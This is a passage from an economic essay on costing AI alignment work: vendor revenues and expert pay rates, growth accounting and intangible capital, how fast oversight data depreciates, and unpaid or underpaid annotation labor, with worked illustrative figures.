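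Newer accounts contain larger numbers but do not solve this problem. Research expenses at Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) reached 3.18 billion yuan in 2025, up 44.9%, and CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026) attributes the increase mainly to staff costs, including shares, and to computing fees. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports research expenses of 2.13 billion yuan, or about $317 million, for the first half of 2026. MiniMax's research spending rose from $124 million to $297 million over the same year, while its revenue reached only $116.6 million, according to MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

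Z.ai budgets compute separately for different stages of training, so it could presumably publish a figure for post-training. Outsiders would still have trouble using that figure to estimate alignment spending, because post-training also improves capability. Z.ai describes GLM-5.3 as having the same design and size as GLM-5.2, with only the amount of post-training changed. The additional month of training went into long tasks and reinforcement learning, and the new model completed over 50% more tasks from start to finish on Z.ai's own coding test, which is mostly a gain in capability.

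### What AI companies pay for expert work

The other way to find the price of human work is to look at the companies that sell it. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, which draws on Mercor's financial documents, reports gross revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it, or $559 million, came from makers of foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT), including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That $559 million is roughly 70 times the most that Z.ai can have spent on purchased annotation in the first half of 2025.

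Gross revenue is the right figure for the full-expense view because it is what the customers paid, but it overstates what the workers earned. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, cites The Information as reporting that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors and that its June revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year. Outlook Business, citing Bloomberg, reports payments to contractors of more than $4 million a day. These figures are reasonably consistent. If contractors receive 60–70% of the amount billed, $4 million a day implies revenue of $2.1–2.4 billion a year, slightly above the June rate for a company that was growing fast.

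These sums are large, but small next to the compute budgets of the biggest customers. Mercor's revenue for 2025 works out at about $360 million. If Anthropic had bought everything Mercor sold that year, it would have spent less than 9% of the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI gives for Anthropic's training compute. Anthropic could have spent more on data, because Mercor has rivals, including Surge AI, Scale AI and Handshake AI. Still, the comparison makes Zhu and Kang's ratio of 3.1 between data-labeling revenue and the compute cost of final training runs less surprising. If those runs were only about 10% of research compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, the same revenue would be about 0.3 times the cost of research compute, so human data could cost more than the final runs but much less than the research as a whole.

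Only some of this work is the kind of oversight that alignment needs. Mercor's contractors help models with tasks such as legal reasoning, medical analysis and complex programming. Some of that help teaches a model to be careful and honest, while some only makes it better at law. Mercor's revenue will also become a less reliable guide to what AI laboratories spend as the company sells more to start-ups and large businesses. It expects foundation-model makers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030.

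Hourly rates are more useful for costing a single project. In October 2026, recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The experts receive these rates, so a developer that hires them through a vendor pays more. If workers get two-thirds of the billed rate, as at Mercor, the sample project's 60,000 expert hours would cost the following.

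| Expert | Pay per hour | Billed rate | 60,000 hours | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the sample project | $100 | $150 | $9.0m | $60.0m |
| Software engineer | $120 | $180 | $10.8m | $61.8m |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | $255 | $15.3m | $66.3m |
| Civil rights attorney | $400 | $600 | $36.0m | $87.0m |

The project's cost rises from 6% to 8.7% of the model's earlier cost if all the experts are attorneys at the highest advertised rate. No real project would hire only attorneys, but one that tests legal advice can't replace them with software engineers. An estimate that uses one rate for all experts can therefore get their cost wrong by a factor of three or four, even if the hours are right.

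The mix of workers also affects the cost. PYMNTS reports that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work. In the sample project, experts do only 11% of the 560,000 hours of annotation and expert work. If their share rose to 30% with total hours unchanged, the combined bill for this work would rise from $15 million to about $30 million, and the whole project would cost $75 million. This is only an illustration, because Prolific's figure is a share of people, who may not all work the same number of hours. The expense figure would be the same whether the extra $15 million bought better oversight or only paid lawyers to do what careful annotators did before.

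A developer's bill can also rise without any change in the work. 茄子's account puts Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, at about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor expects 46% in 2027 and 56% by 2030. If pay were the only direct cost, an expert who earns $100 an hour would cost the customer

100 / (1 − margin),

which is $149 at a margin of 33%, $185 at 46% and $227 at 56%. Over 60,000 hours, the last of these would add about $4.7 million to the developer's expenses compared with the first, while the same people did the same work for the same pay. Mercor's forecast does not have to come true in this way. It expects the improvement to come from its growing size and a different mix of business, and competition could keep its prices down. But a rise in what developers spend on oversight is weak evidence that they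 are getting more of it.

Some of that change in business will make the human work harder to see. In July 2026 Mercor announced it was buying Deeptune, a start-up that designs simulated software in which models can practice tasks. People have to design each of these environments and decide what counts as success in it, but a laboratory that buys a finished one is billed for a product rather than for hours. In the formula, the cost moves from hb to T, so the total stays correct, but anyone who estimates human work by counting hours will miss some of it.

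Timing causes a similar problem. Z.ai records all its research spending as an expense in the period when it occurs, as companies commonly do when they cannot be sure the research will pay off. If the company reuses rankings in a later year, that year's expenses therefore do not include the cost of collecting them.

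## Counting oversight work as investment in a lasting asset

Treating oversight work as an investment means spreading the cost of reusable rankings and rubrics over the models that use them, as a bakery spreads the cost of an oven over years of bread. The cost of each year's bread includes that year's wear on the oven and a return on the money tied up in it.

Rankings and rubrics are harder to account for than physical equipment because nobody can see them wear out, and a developer that makes its own has no market price to use. Economists have had the same problem with software, research and staff training. They call these intangible capital, meaning lasting productive assets without physical form, and they learned to measure it through growth accounting.

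### Growth accounting and its remainder

Growth accounting splits the growth of output into a part due to labor, a part due to capital and an unexplained remainder. The economist Robert Solow set out the method in 1957. In its simplest form it is

g_Q = s_L g_L + s_K g_K + g_A,

where g_Q, g_L and g_K are the yearly growth rates of output, labor and capital. The weights s_L and s_K are the shares of income that go to workers and to the owners of capital. They stand in for how much each input contributes, on the assumption that an input earns what it adds to output. Suppose output grows by 5%, labor by 2% and capital by 6%, and workers receive 70% of income. Labor then accounts for 1.4 percentage points of the growth and capital for 1.8. The other 1.8 points are the remainder, g_A.

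Economists usually call the remainder total factor productivity and read it as progress in turning inputs into output. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) also gives an older and more modest description, a "measure of our ignorance". Nobody observes g_A directly, so any mistake in measuring output, labor or capital ends up in it.

Such a mistake arises when accountants treat spending on lasting intangibles as a current expense. For example, a company might have 100 employees and no capital. In the first year, everyone serves customers, and sales are $100m. In the second year, ten people write rubrics instead, and sales fall to $90m. In the third year, everyone serves customers again, and the rubrics help them sell $106m.

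If the company expenses the rubrics, its output falls by 10% and then rises by 17.8%, even though the same 100 people work there throughout. The remainder absorbs both changes, so the company seems to become much worse at its job and then much better. If it counts the rubrics as a $10m investment, output in the second year is $100m, the same as in the first. The extra $6m in the third year comes from the new asset and would cover $5m of wear and a 10% return on the $10m. The remainder is then zero in the second and third years. Expensing therefore understates output while people are building the asset and capital once it is in use.

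The corrected equation has one more term:

g_Q = s_L g_L + s_K g_K + s_R g_R + g_A,

where R is the stock of intangible capital and output now includes new intangibles as well as ordinary goods and services.

### Intangibles in US growth

Corrado, Hulten and Sichel (2009), in *Intangible Capital and U.S. Economic Growth*, applied this equation to US businesses outside farming. They counted spending as investment if its purpose was to raise future output or consumption, even if the resulting asset was hard to see or sell. They included software, scientific research, product design, brands, staff training and the time managers spend reorganizing a firm. In work published in 2005, they had estimated that US businesses invested about $1 trillion in intangibles in 1999, roughly as much as in buildings and equipment. Less than 15% of that was software, the main intangible that the official accounts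 had begun to include.

For the 2009 study they estimated spending on each kind of intangible back to the 1950s, and kept only the part likely to last more than a year. They counted about 60% of advertising, for example, on the grounds that an advertisement for this week's sale has no lasting effect. They then adjusted for inflation and built up each stock year by year:

R(t) = N(t) + (1 − δ) R(t − 1).

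This year's stock is new investment N plus what is left of last year's stock after a fraction δ has worn out. To work out how much income each stock earned, they used its user cost, the yearly cost of using an asset. Leaving out taxes, the user cost per dollar of stock is

r + δ − π,

where r is the return its owner requires, δ is depreciation and π is any expected rise in the asset's price.

Including intangibles changed the sources of growth more than it changed the growth rate. The rows below show yearly growth in output per hour and how many percentage points each source contributed.

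| | 1973–95, without intangibles | 1973–95, with | 1995–2003, without | 1995–2003, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 1.36% | 1.63% | 2.78% | 3.09% |
| All capital | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.68 |
| Intangible capital alone | 0 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Workers' skills and experience | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Remainder | 0.48 | 0.41 | 1.42 | 1.08 |

For the later period, the unexplained remainder fell from 51% of growth to 35% once those assets were counted as investment. Much of it had been the return on assets that firms had paid for and written off as expenses. The productivity speed-up of the mid-1990s was still about 1.4 points, but capital now explained more of it.

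Counting intangible investment also lowered labor's share of income in 2000–03 from 70% to 60%. Workers earned about $4.9 trillion a year under either method, but measured total income rose from $7.0 trillion to $8.2 trillion. Accounts that expense intangibles can therefore overstate labor's importance, even when they record every wage correctly.

These results depend on depreciation rates for which Corrado and colleagues had little evidence. They assumed 20% a year for research, 33% for computerized information and 60% for brands. For staff training and reorganization, perhaps the closest item on their list to oversight work, they used 40%, the average of the rates for research and brands. They also assumed that an investment becomes useful in the year a firm makes it.

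### Productivity that looks too low, then too high

A new technology makes these errors larger for a time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied technologies that spread through a whole economy, such as electricity and computers. To benefit from one, a firm has to retrain staff and reorganize its work as well as buy machines. While it does this, it uses labor and capital to build assets that its accounts don't show, so its measured productivity growth is too low. Later the hidden assets help produce ordinary output, and measured growth is too high. The error is called the "productivity J-curve" because its plot over time dips and then rises like the letter J.

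For a single kind of capital, the gap between true and measured productivity growth is

m × i × (g_I − g_K).

Here m is the hidden investment per dollar of measured investment, i is measured investment as a share of output, g_I is the growth rate of measured investment, and g_K is the growth rate of the capital stock. Suppose firms make $2 of hidden investment for every measured dollar, and measured investment is 5% of output. If investment grows by 40% a year while the stock grows by 20%, measured productivity growth is too low by 2 × 0.05 × (0.40 − 0.20) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. If investment growth later slows to 5% while the stock grows by 15%, measured productivity growth is 1 point too high. The error disappears once investment and the stock grow at the same rate, even if firms keep making hidden investments.

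Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated m from share prices. If investors value a firm at more than its recorded assets would cost to replace, the excess may reflect assets that the accounts omit. Each dollar of research capital was associated with $1.85 to $2.98 of market value, depending on what else they controlled for. This method assumes that the stock market values firms correctly, so a bubble would look like hidden capital. It also cannot separate hidden assets from the ordinary cost of expanding quickly.

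Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that, after adjusting for intangibles, the level of US productivity was 11.3% higher than the official measure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% higher at the end of 2017. The journal version of *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) gives the same 15.9% for intangibles related to computer hardware and software.

They also asked whether hidden investment in AI could explain the slowdown in US growth after the 2008 recession. The missing output was about $107 billion in 2017. Measured corporate investment in AI was only $26–39 billion in 2016, so explaining the gap would have required another $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment for each measured dollar. They considered this possible for 2017 but unlikely for earlier years, when much less money went into AI, and concluded that the effects were small but growing. These figures predate ChatGPT by about five years, so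 they are weak evidence of the size of the effect now.

### Valuing data by what it cost to make

National statisticians have recently had to put a value on data. The System of National Accounts is the international standard for measuring economies, including GDP. Its 2008 version counted the cost of arranging data in a database but excluded the cost of acquiring or producing the data. The UN Economic and Social Council's *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025) describes the 2025 version as an update for developments such as globalization and digitalization. The new version treats data as an asset that people produce.

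Firms make most of their data for their own use, so it usually has no sale price. The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter of the new standard, values such data at its cost of production, including planning, collecting and recording it. According to an earlier United Nations guidance note, national accounts already treat other intellectual property this way when a firm makes it for its own use.

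The Eurostat-IMF task team's *Handbook on measuring data in the System of National Accounts* sets out the calculation. Statisticians list the occupations that produce data, then multiply the number of employees in each by the average wage and by the share of their work that goes into producing data. They add a mark-up for other inputs, wear on equipment and a return on capital. By default, they base the mark-up on the ratio of output to pay in computing and information services. If 50 employees on $200,000 a year spend 40% of their time producing data, the labor costs $4m. If output in those industries is twice the wage bill, they record the data at $8m.

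*Valuing the U.S. Data Economy Using Machine Learning and Online Job Postings* applies this method, estimating the time factors from the text of job advertisements, and finds that US businesses' investment in their own data grew from $84 billion in 2002 to $186 billion in 2021. The UK government's *Data investment in the UK, 2024* also sums costs, and calls this the most straightforward way to estimate the data investment that national accounts miss. However, summing costs doesn't show how valuable the data are, so a thousand careless ratings enter the accounts at the same value as a thousand careful ones if they cost the same.

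Under the new rules, statisticians should record training data separately from the AI program, because the data could have other uses. They may include it in the cost of the program only if it was assembled solely for that program and can't be reused. They should also count data that lasts less than a year as a current expense if its cost is known. Since firms rarely know this cost, the Eurostat-IMF task team recommends counting all the data as investment and allowing for the short-lived part in the average service life, which is five years by default. Corrado and colleagues divided 1.65 by a five-year service life to get their 33% depreciation rate for computerized information.

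### The sample project as an investment

None of these economists or statisticians applies the method to AI alignment, so what follows extends their work and uses invented figures. It treats ratings, rubrics and test sets as the investment. Ratings fit the national accounts' definition of data quite well, because someone observes a person's judgment and records it digitally for use in production. A rubric fits less clearly, because an expert composes it rather than observing it, but it meets Corrado and colleagues' broader test if the developer writes it for use on later models.

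The task team also counts adding or improving information as investment, but not analyzing that information to reach a conclusion. Recording the prompts that defeat a model's safeguards would therefore build an asset, but reading the record to decide whether to release the model would not.

Suppose the sample project's $20m for annotation, expert work and red-teaming all goes into reusable ratings, rubrics and test sets, and the other $40m, for staff and compute, produces nothing of lasting value. This is a simplification, because some expert review serves only one release and some staff build lasting tools. The $20m needs no mark-up because it already includes vendors' overhead and profit.

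The developer repeats the project every year. Its reusable assets lose 50% of their value a year, and it starts using them in the year it buys them. The developer requires a 10% return. If prices don't change, the user cost is 60% of the stock.

| Year | Stock of reusable assets | Depreciation | Required return | Other spending | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20m | $10m | $2m | $40m | $52m |
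| 2 | $30m | $15m | $3m | $40m | $58m |
| 3 | $35m | $17.5m | $3.5m | $40m | $61m |
| Long run | $40m | $20m | $4m | $40m | $64m |

The cost is $60m every year on the full-expense view, but $52m in the first year on the investment view because half of the new assets' value remains for later models. Yearly wear then grows with the stock of assets until it equals the $20m that the developer spends on new ones. The long-run cost is $4m above the expense figure because it includes a return on the $40m tied up in the assets. The developer receives no bill for this return because it is an opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of the money.

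Over the whole life of an asset, the two views give the same cost in present value. A $20m purchase produces charges of $12m, $6m, $3m and so on, each half the one before, which add up to $24m. If the charges fall at the end of each year and the developer discounts them at 10%, they are worth $20m on the day of purchase. The investment view therefore changes how the cost of oversight is divided among models but doesn't reduce it.

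Part of the rise from $52m to $64m also reflects greater use of oversight assets. The third model uses $35m of them, while the first uses $20m. A developer satisfied with the original $20m would need to buy only $10m a year to replace what wears out. It would then spend $60m in the first year and $50m in each later year, while the investment view would put the cost at $52m every year. Treating the assets as expenses would create a small version of the J-curve, making the developer look more efficient at alignment after the first model even though every model used the same amount of compute, staff and reusable material.

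If spending on reusable assets grows by more than 25% a year, the yearly charge stays below the year's spending for as long as the growth lasts, because most of the stock is always new. Z.ai's research spending on payroll and outsourced services rose about sevenfold in two years. If oversight spending grew that fast and the sample project's other assumptions held, the charge would settle at about 74% of the year's spending on reusable assets.

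Falling prices, by contrast, raise the user cost. If AI tools make new rubrics 20% cheaper next year, the rubrics a developer already owns lose value even if they work as well as before. The user cost becomes 10% + 50% + 20% = 80%, and the charge on the first $20m rises from $12m to $16m.

### How long oversight data stays useful

The 50% depreciation rate is the weakest part of the calculation, so the next table shows the sample project recalculated at other rates. Corrado and colleagues used the 20% rate for research, and the 33% rate corresponds to the task team's five-year life.

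| Depreciation per year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $46.0m | $50.8m | $54.6m | $70.0m |
| 33% | $48.6m | $54.4m | $58.2m | $66.1m |
| 50% | $52.0m | $58.0m | $61.0m | $64.0m |
| 80% | $58.0m | $61.6m | $62.3m | $62.5m |

The depreciation rate matters most for the first model, whose cost ranges from $46m to $58m. In the long run, longer-lasting assets lead to a higher total cost because the developer has far more of them to use. At 20% depreciation, it eventually holds $100m of usable assets, compared with $25m at 80%. However, each dollar of assets costs it only 30 cents a year at the lower rate, compared with 90 cents at the higher one.

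In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike reports that OpenAI saved time by reusing earlier work, with the total falling from nine months for one model to three for the next. This is evidence for a low depreciation rate. If time were a good measure of cost, and the whole drop came from old work that still had value, at least two-thirds of that work would have survived from one model to the next.

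Neither condition is likely to hold exactly. Some of the saving came from code, which can outlast the data it processes. Leike also says each step usually needs repeated attempts and debugging, so a team that has done it before should be faster even if all the rankings are new. A developer can also save months of waiting without reducing its annotation bill by the same proportion. The example shows that reuse is valuable, but it doesn't give a depreciation rate for ratings.

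Leike warned that this saving would not last. If stronger models need new methods, old rankings could lose most of their value at once instead of losing half each year. If this happened to the sample project after the third year, the developer would have to write off the $17.5m of old assets it would have carried into the fourth year. The fourth year would then cost $69.5m instead of $62.5m, even though the developer would still spend $60m, as in every other year.

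A developer that expects such breaks should build them into the depreciation rate from the beginning. If there is a one-in-four chance each year that a new model makes the whole stock useless, a dollar of assets keeps an average of 37.5 cents of its value (0.5 × 0.75), so the rate is 62.5%. The first year's cost rises from $52m to $54.5m.

Leike considered two possibilities for the alignment research that AI systems might one day do. Every generation of models might need a fixed amount of new work, in which case little of the old work carries over. Or researchers might find a solution that works however capable models become. Such a solution would be an asset that never depreciates, and at a 10% required return, a $20m solution would cost $2m a year forever. Today's rankings and rubrics presumably fall somewhere between these extremes.

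More recent evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024 after software developers had checked them. OpenAI stopped relying on it in February 2026. If the set lost its value evenly over those 18 months, it depreciated by about 67% of its original value a year. It measures coding skill, not alignment, but tests of refusals or honesty can lose value in the same ways.

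OpenAI's reasons for its decision matter for the accounts. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the test, models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese business news article about companies that sell training data, reports that OpenAI found substantive faults in 59.4% of 138 tasks, or 82 tasks. The 138 tasks may not be typical of the whole set.

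A test question loses its value once a model has seen it, and depreciation is the right way to record that loss. A question with a faulty answer key was defective from the start. If 60% of the questions in a $5m test set are faulty, only $2m should be counted as an asset, and the other $3m is waste. The two problems are hard to tell apart in practice because faults often go unnoticed until models improve. A few bad questions hardly affect the result when a model fails most of the test, but they may account for most of its remaining failures once it can solve nearly everything else.

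The market for training data gives mixed evidence on how quickly the data loses value. 虎嗅网 reports that a supplier can rarely sell the same material to a laboratory twice, so after delivering work on one branch of law, it has to move on to another. This could mean that the data depreciates rapidly, or equally that the laboratory still has the first batch and finds it useful. Repeated orders for new subjects show that the stock of data is growing, but they are little evidence of how fast the older data loses value. Mercor, which would benefit from a large market, told 虎嗅网 that the leading laboratories had obtained only 2–5% of the data they would need. If that is even roughly right, most of the investment is still to come, and accounts that treat oversight as an immediate expense will overstate its yearly cost for some time.

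How a supplier builds the material also affects how long it lasts. Many suppliers still deliver fixed records of a person working through a task step by step. If a model takes a different route, the record may not contain a response to its actions. A simulated office, with email and a calendar that react to whatever the model does, can handle routes its designers never tried. It costs more to build but should depreciate more slowly, so a developer who compares only purchase prices could choose the wrong one.

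Developers could measure depreciation directly. 虎嗅网 reports that laboratories have begun to calculate the return on the data they buy by running ablations, which compare models trained with and without a particular part of the data. If a developer repeated an ablation on each new model, it would see how quickly an old set of rankings stopped helping. It would have to compare the models on tasks that still matter to it, because a set of rankings can keep raising scores on an old test long after it stops improving the behavior the developer cares about.

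## Counting unpaid and underpaid work

The first three views start from what a developer spends. The widest view adds work that the developer gets free, or for less than it is worth. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri made a well-known case for noticing such work in *Ghost Work* (2019), a book based on fieldwork with online workers in the United States and India. "Ghost work" is their name for the human labor, rarely seen by the public, behind websites and AI systems. An ordinary employer pays to find staff, train them and keep them available between jobs. Gray and Suri argued that online labor platforms had shifted much of this expense to workers, who search for tasks, learn new instructions and watch for new postings without pay.

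If some oversight work goes unpaid, a developer's bill understates how much human work alignment takes. A company that repeated the project with its own employees would have to pay for the unbilled hours.

### How much time goes unpaid

For *Digital labour platforms and the future of work* (2018), the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, surveyed 3,500 workers in 75 countries on five platforms that offer very small online tasks. Their average pay was $4.43 an hour, but Gizmodo reported that it fell to $3.31 once the ILO included time spent on unpaid activities such as searching for tasks. The difference implies about 20 unpaid minutes for every paid hour. The World Economic Forum's *Digital Labour Platforms Impact Working Conditions. Here's How* (2020) also gives 20 minutes, and lists qualification tests and checking clients' reputations among the unpaid tasks. Another study,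 of Amazon Mechanical Turk, cited in *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), found that the median wage fell by nearly the same proportion, from $3.76 to $2.83.

Averages like these can hide large differences between workers. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2017) measured the time workers spent on tasks they accepted but returned unfinished. The mean was 17.2 hours per worker and the median was 0.9, so a small number of workers account for most of the total. Some of them may have left tasks open without working on them.

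The percentages are also easy to misread, because unpaid work can be given as a share of all working time or of paid time. Bot Populi's *In Search of Flexibility* reports 18.6 paid and 6.2 unpaid hours in a typical week, so unpaid work is 25% of all working time but a third of paid time. The sample project has 500,000 paid annotation hours and an assumed 125,000 unpaid hours. Its unpaid work is therefore 25% of paid time, or 15 minutes per paid hour, which is a little below what the surveys found.

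Unpaid time doesn't always need a separate entry. A plumber who charges nothing for the drive to a customer's house can charge more for the repair, and adding the cost of the drive would then count it twice. ILO slides published by WageIndicator make this point about self-employed people in general, but argue that competition on online platforms makes it hard for workers to raise their prices enough. The slides put freelancers' unpaid work at an average of eight hours a week.

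### Professionals who work off the clock

Higher hourly rates have not ended unpaid work. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who produce training data for a March 2026 feature in The Verge, which the news site 凤凰网 published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*. Many wrote rubrics, or model answers to go with them, for Mercor. One of them, a former content marketer whom Dzieza calls Katya, had first seen the work advertised at $45 an hour and up. Her first project stopped after two days, and Mercor later canceled it. A later project was almost the same, but it paid $8 an hour less and also required her to find questions the model would get wrong, with no extra time. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed said that demands rose while time limits and pay fell.

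Mercor's workers install a program called Insightful, which records what they do on their computers, and the company may deduct time that the program classes as unproductive. Chris, a television writer, worried that managers would drop him for being slow, so he turned the program off while he read instructions. When he ran over the time limit, he turned it off again and finished the task for free. A record of billable hours would not include this unpaid work. Another screenwriter spent five weeks waiting for a project that was always about to start. Data companies say they need the software to record hours accurately and to stop workers from secretly using AI.

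A retail specialist's time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. If a task still took her eight hours and she could bill only three and a half at $45 an hour, she would earn less than $20 for each hour she worked. In fact, she turned off the tracker and asked chatbots to make her questions harder, then to make them sound more human. Her customer was paying for human expertise, but chatbots did some of the work. Underpayment can therefore lower the quality of oversight as well as hide its cost.

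Dzieza's interviews can't show how common such experiences are. Longreads quotes a screenwriter who called the work "the gig economy to the very extreme", but also Dzieza's observation that fast and lucky workers with the right expertise can make decent money. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, new graduates and people who do the work alongside full-time jobs.

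Advertised rates vary widely between companies. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists median rates, as of December 4, 2026, of $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners for US residents working in law, medicine and finance. These are offers for hours that workers may never get, so they are a poor guide to monthly earnings.

### Low pay and disturbing material

Pay is far lower in many of the countries where annotators live. In *Data Work in Egypt*, Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025) surveyed several hundred people who work through online platforms. Respondents earned an average of $1.22 an hour, slightly more than Egypt's average of $1.01. Forty hours a week at that rate would bring in about $211 a month, well above the minimum wage of $147. But respondents averaged only 12.3 hours a week and $58.76 a month, and for many, income changed sharply from month to month.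 Their main problem seems to have been a shortage of paid hours. The survey also covers work unrelated to AI oversight, such as watching videos to inflate their view counts.

*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 134 data workers in Kenya. About half worked 40 to 60 hours a week. The most common pay was $200–300 a month, compared with a national average of $540. A worker with those hours and that pay would earn roughly $0.80 to $1.70 an hour. Seventy-nine said they had worked directly for a large technology company at some point, including 51 for OpenAI.

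Two-thirds of the Kenyan workers had seen graphic content at work, and 60 of them saw it every day. Wilson and colleagues found no sign that people with more exposure earned more, even among workers with similar hours and experience. Economists often estimate the cost of a dangerous job from the extra pay that workers demand to do it. That method would put the cost of exposure here at zero, although earlier studies of content moderators report severe stress and symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress disorder. The respondents came from a messaging channel run by a workers' collective, whose members may have had worse experiences than most.

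Some of this exposure comes directly from alignment work, because people have to read and label descriptions of violence or abuse to teach a model to recognize them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites Billy Perrigo's January 2023 report in Time that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers earning less than $2 an hour to make ChatGPT less toxic.

A rough calculation shows that such harm could be serious for workers and still barely affect the alignment tax. The sample project's 500,000 annotation hours equal a year of full-time work for 250 people. If 45% of them saw graphic material every day, as in the Kenyan survey, that would be about 112 people. If each needed $5,000 for treatment and lost earnings, the total of $560,000 would add less than 0.06 percentage points to the tax. The $5,000 is a guess, and a payment of that size might not come close to making up for lasting trauma.

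Other losses are harder to price. Bangladeshi platform workers interviewed for *Ghostcrafting AI* (2025) had to sign non-disclosure agreements and could not show finished projects to future clients, so they lost part of the career benefit that freelance work normally brings. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) describes annotation workshops where the researchers debated whether they could fairly measure participation by hours or by articles annotated, since the same task was harder on some people than on others.

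Outsiders often lack basic figures. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks described in 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025. About 90% of the descriptions explained how the researchers recruited annotators, but only 19% mentioned training. Papers often left out pay, particularly when people were evaluating a model rather than building a dataset.

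### Two ways to value unpaid work

Economists have long faced a similar problem with cooking, cleaning and childcare at home, which national accounts mostly leave out because nobody pays for them. Economists price this work in two standard ways. The replacement-cost method uses the cost of hiring someone else to do it. The opportunity-cost method uses what the person could have earned in the same time. If a lawyer who could earn $100 an hour spends an hour cleaning, and a cleaner charges $20, the hour is worth $20 by the first method and $100 by the second.

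Margaret Reid, an economist who studied household production in the 1930s, proposed that an activity should count as work if a person could pay somebody else to do it. Her test counts cooking as work but not eating.

The replacement cost of an annotator's unpaid hours is the wage a developer would have to pay an employee for the same hours, including training and time between tasks. This calculation replaces the annotator herself because nobody else can learn the instructions for her. The opportunity cost is what the annotator could have earned elsewhere, which may be about $1 an hour in Egypt and much more in the United States. It is lower if she can do other things while she waits.

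Users' ratings raise a different difficulty. When someone clicks a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer, a developer can use that click to train the next model. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra, Jaron Lanier, Glen Weyl and colleagues criticized the usual view of such data as a by-product of people enjoying a free service, and proposed treating it as work that deserves pay. They argued partly on grounds of efficiency, since people who get nothing for their data have little reason to make it good. They also thought a few large platforms had enough power as buyers to keep the price near zero.

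The sample project values 50,000 hours of user ratings at $20 an hour, an estimate of what users could have earned, for a total of $1 million. At five seconds per click, that is 36 million ratings. A paid annotator might need two minutes to read and rate each answer, so replacing every click would take 1.2 million hours and cost $14.4 million at the billed rate of $12. No developer would buy that many ratings, and if 100,000 careful ones were just as useful, they would cost only $40,000. The replacement cost therefore depends on whether one replaces the clicks or the benefit they bring, and the project's $1 million falls within a very wide range. Five seconds of a user's leisure may also have no opportunity cost, since few people could have sold those seconds to an employer.

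More than 13,500 volunteers contributed to OpenAssistant Conversations, a public dataset released in 2023 for training assistants like ChatGPT. They supplied 161,443 messages and 461,292 quality ratings. If each message took five minutes and each rating 30 seconds, they worked about 17,300 hours. Developers who download the dataset pay nothing for this work, which would have cost about $208,000 at $12 an hour.

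The estimated value of volunteer red-teaming depends heavily on which paid workers the volunteers are assumed to replace. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, more than 2,200 people tried to make leading chatbots misbehave in 50-minute sessions. Their time, about 1,800 hours, was worth around $460,000 at the sample project's rate for red-teamers but $22,000 at its rate for annotators. The higher figure makes sense only if the volunteers found as many faults per hour as professionals would have. Many presumably came because it was fun, so they may have given up little by taking part.

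### What it would cost to write the training text

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated the value of the unpaid work behind the books, articles and web pages from which language models first learn. They used the replacement-cost method, calculating what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 models released between 2016 and 2024. They deliberately kept the estimate low by assuming that writers would produce 30 words a minute, with almost no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. This works out at about a fifth of a cent per word, or $2.1 billion for a trillion words.

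Even so, writing the training text would generally have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, the latter above the range Kandpal and Raffel give in their summary. For several recent models, the text alone would have cost over $10 billion. More realistic assumptions would raise these figures. At Kandpal and Raffel's rates, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 to write, whereas its publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition before printing.

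The opportunity-cost method gives almost the opposite answer. Someone who wrote a blog post in 2012 wrote it for her readers and gave up no more time when a developer copied it years later. She may lose income if the resulting model competes with her, but that loss has little to do with how long the post took to write. Kandpal and Raffel also discuss the objection that a programmer who learns from a blog post and earns a promotion as a result owes its author nothing. They acknowledge that mandatory payment could leave only the richest companies able to train large models.

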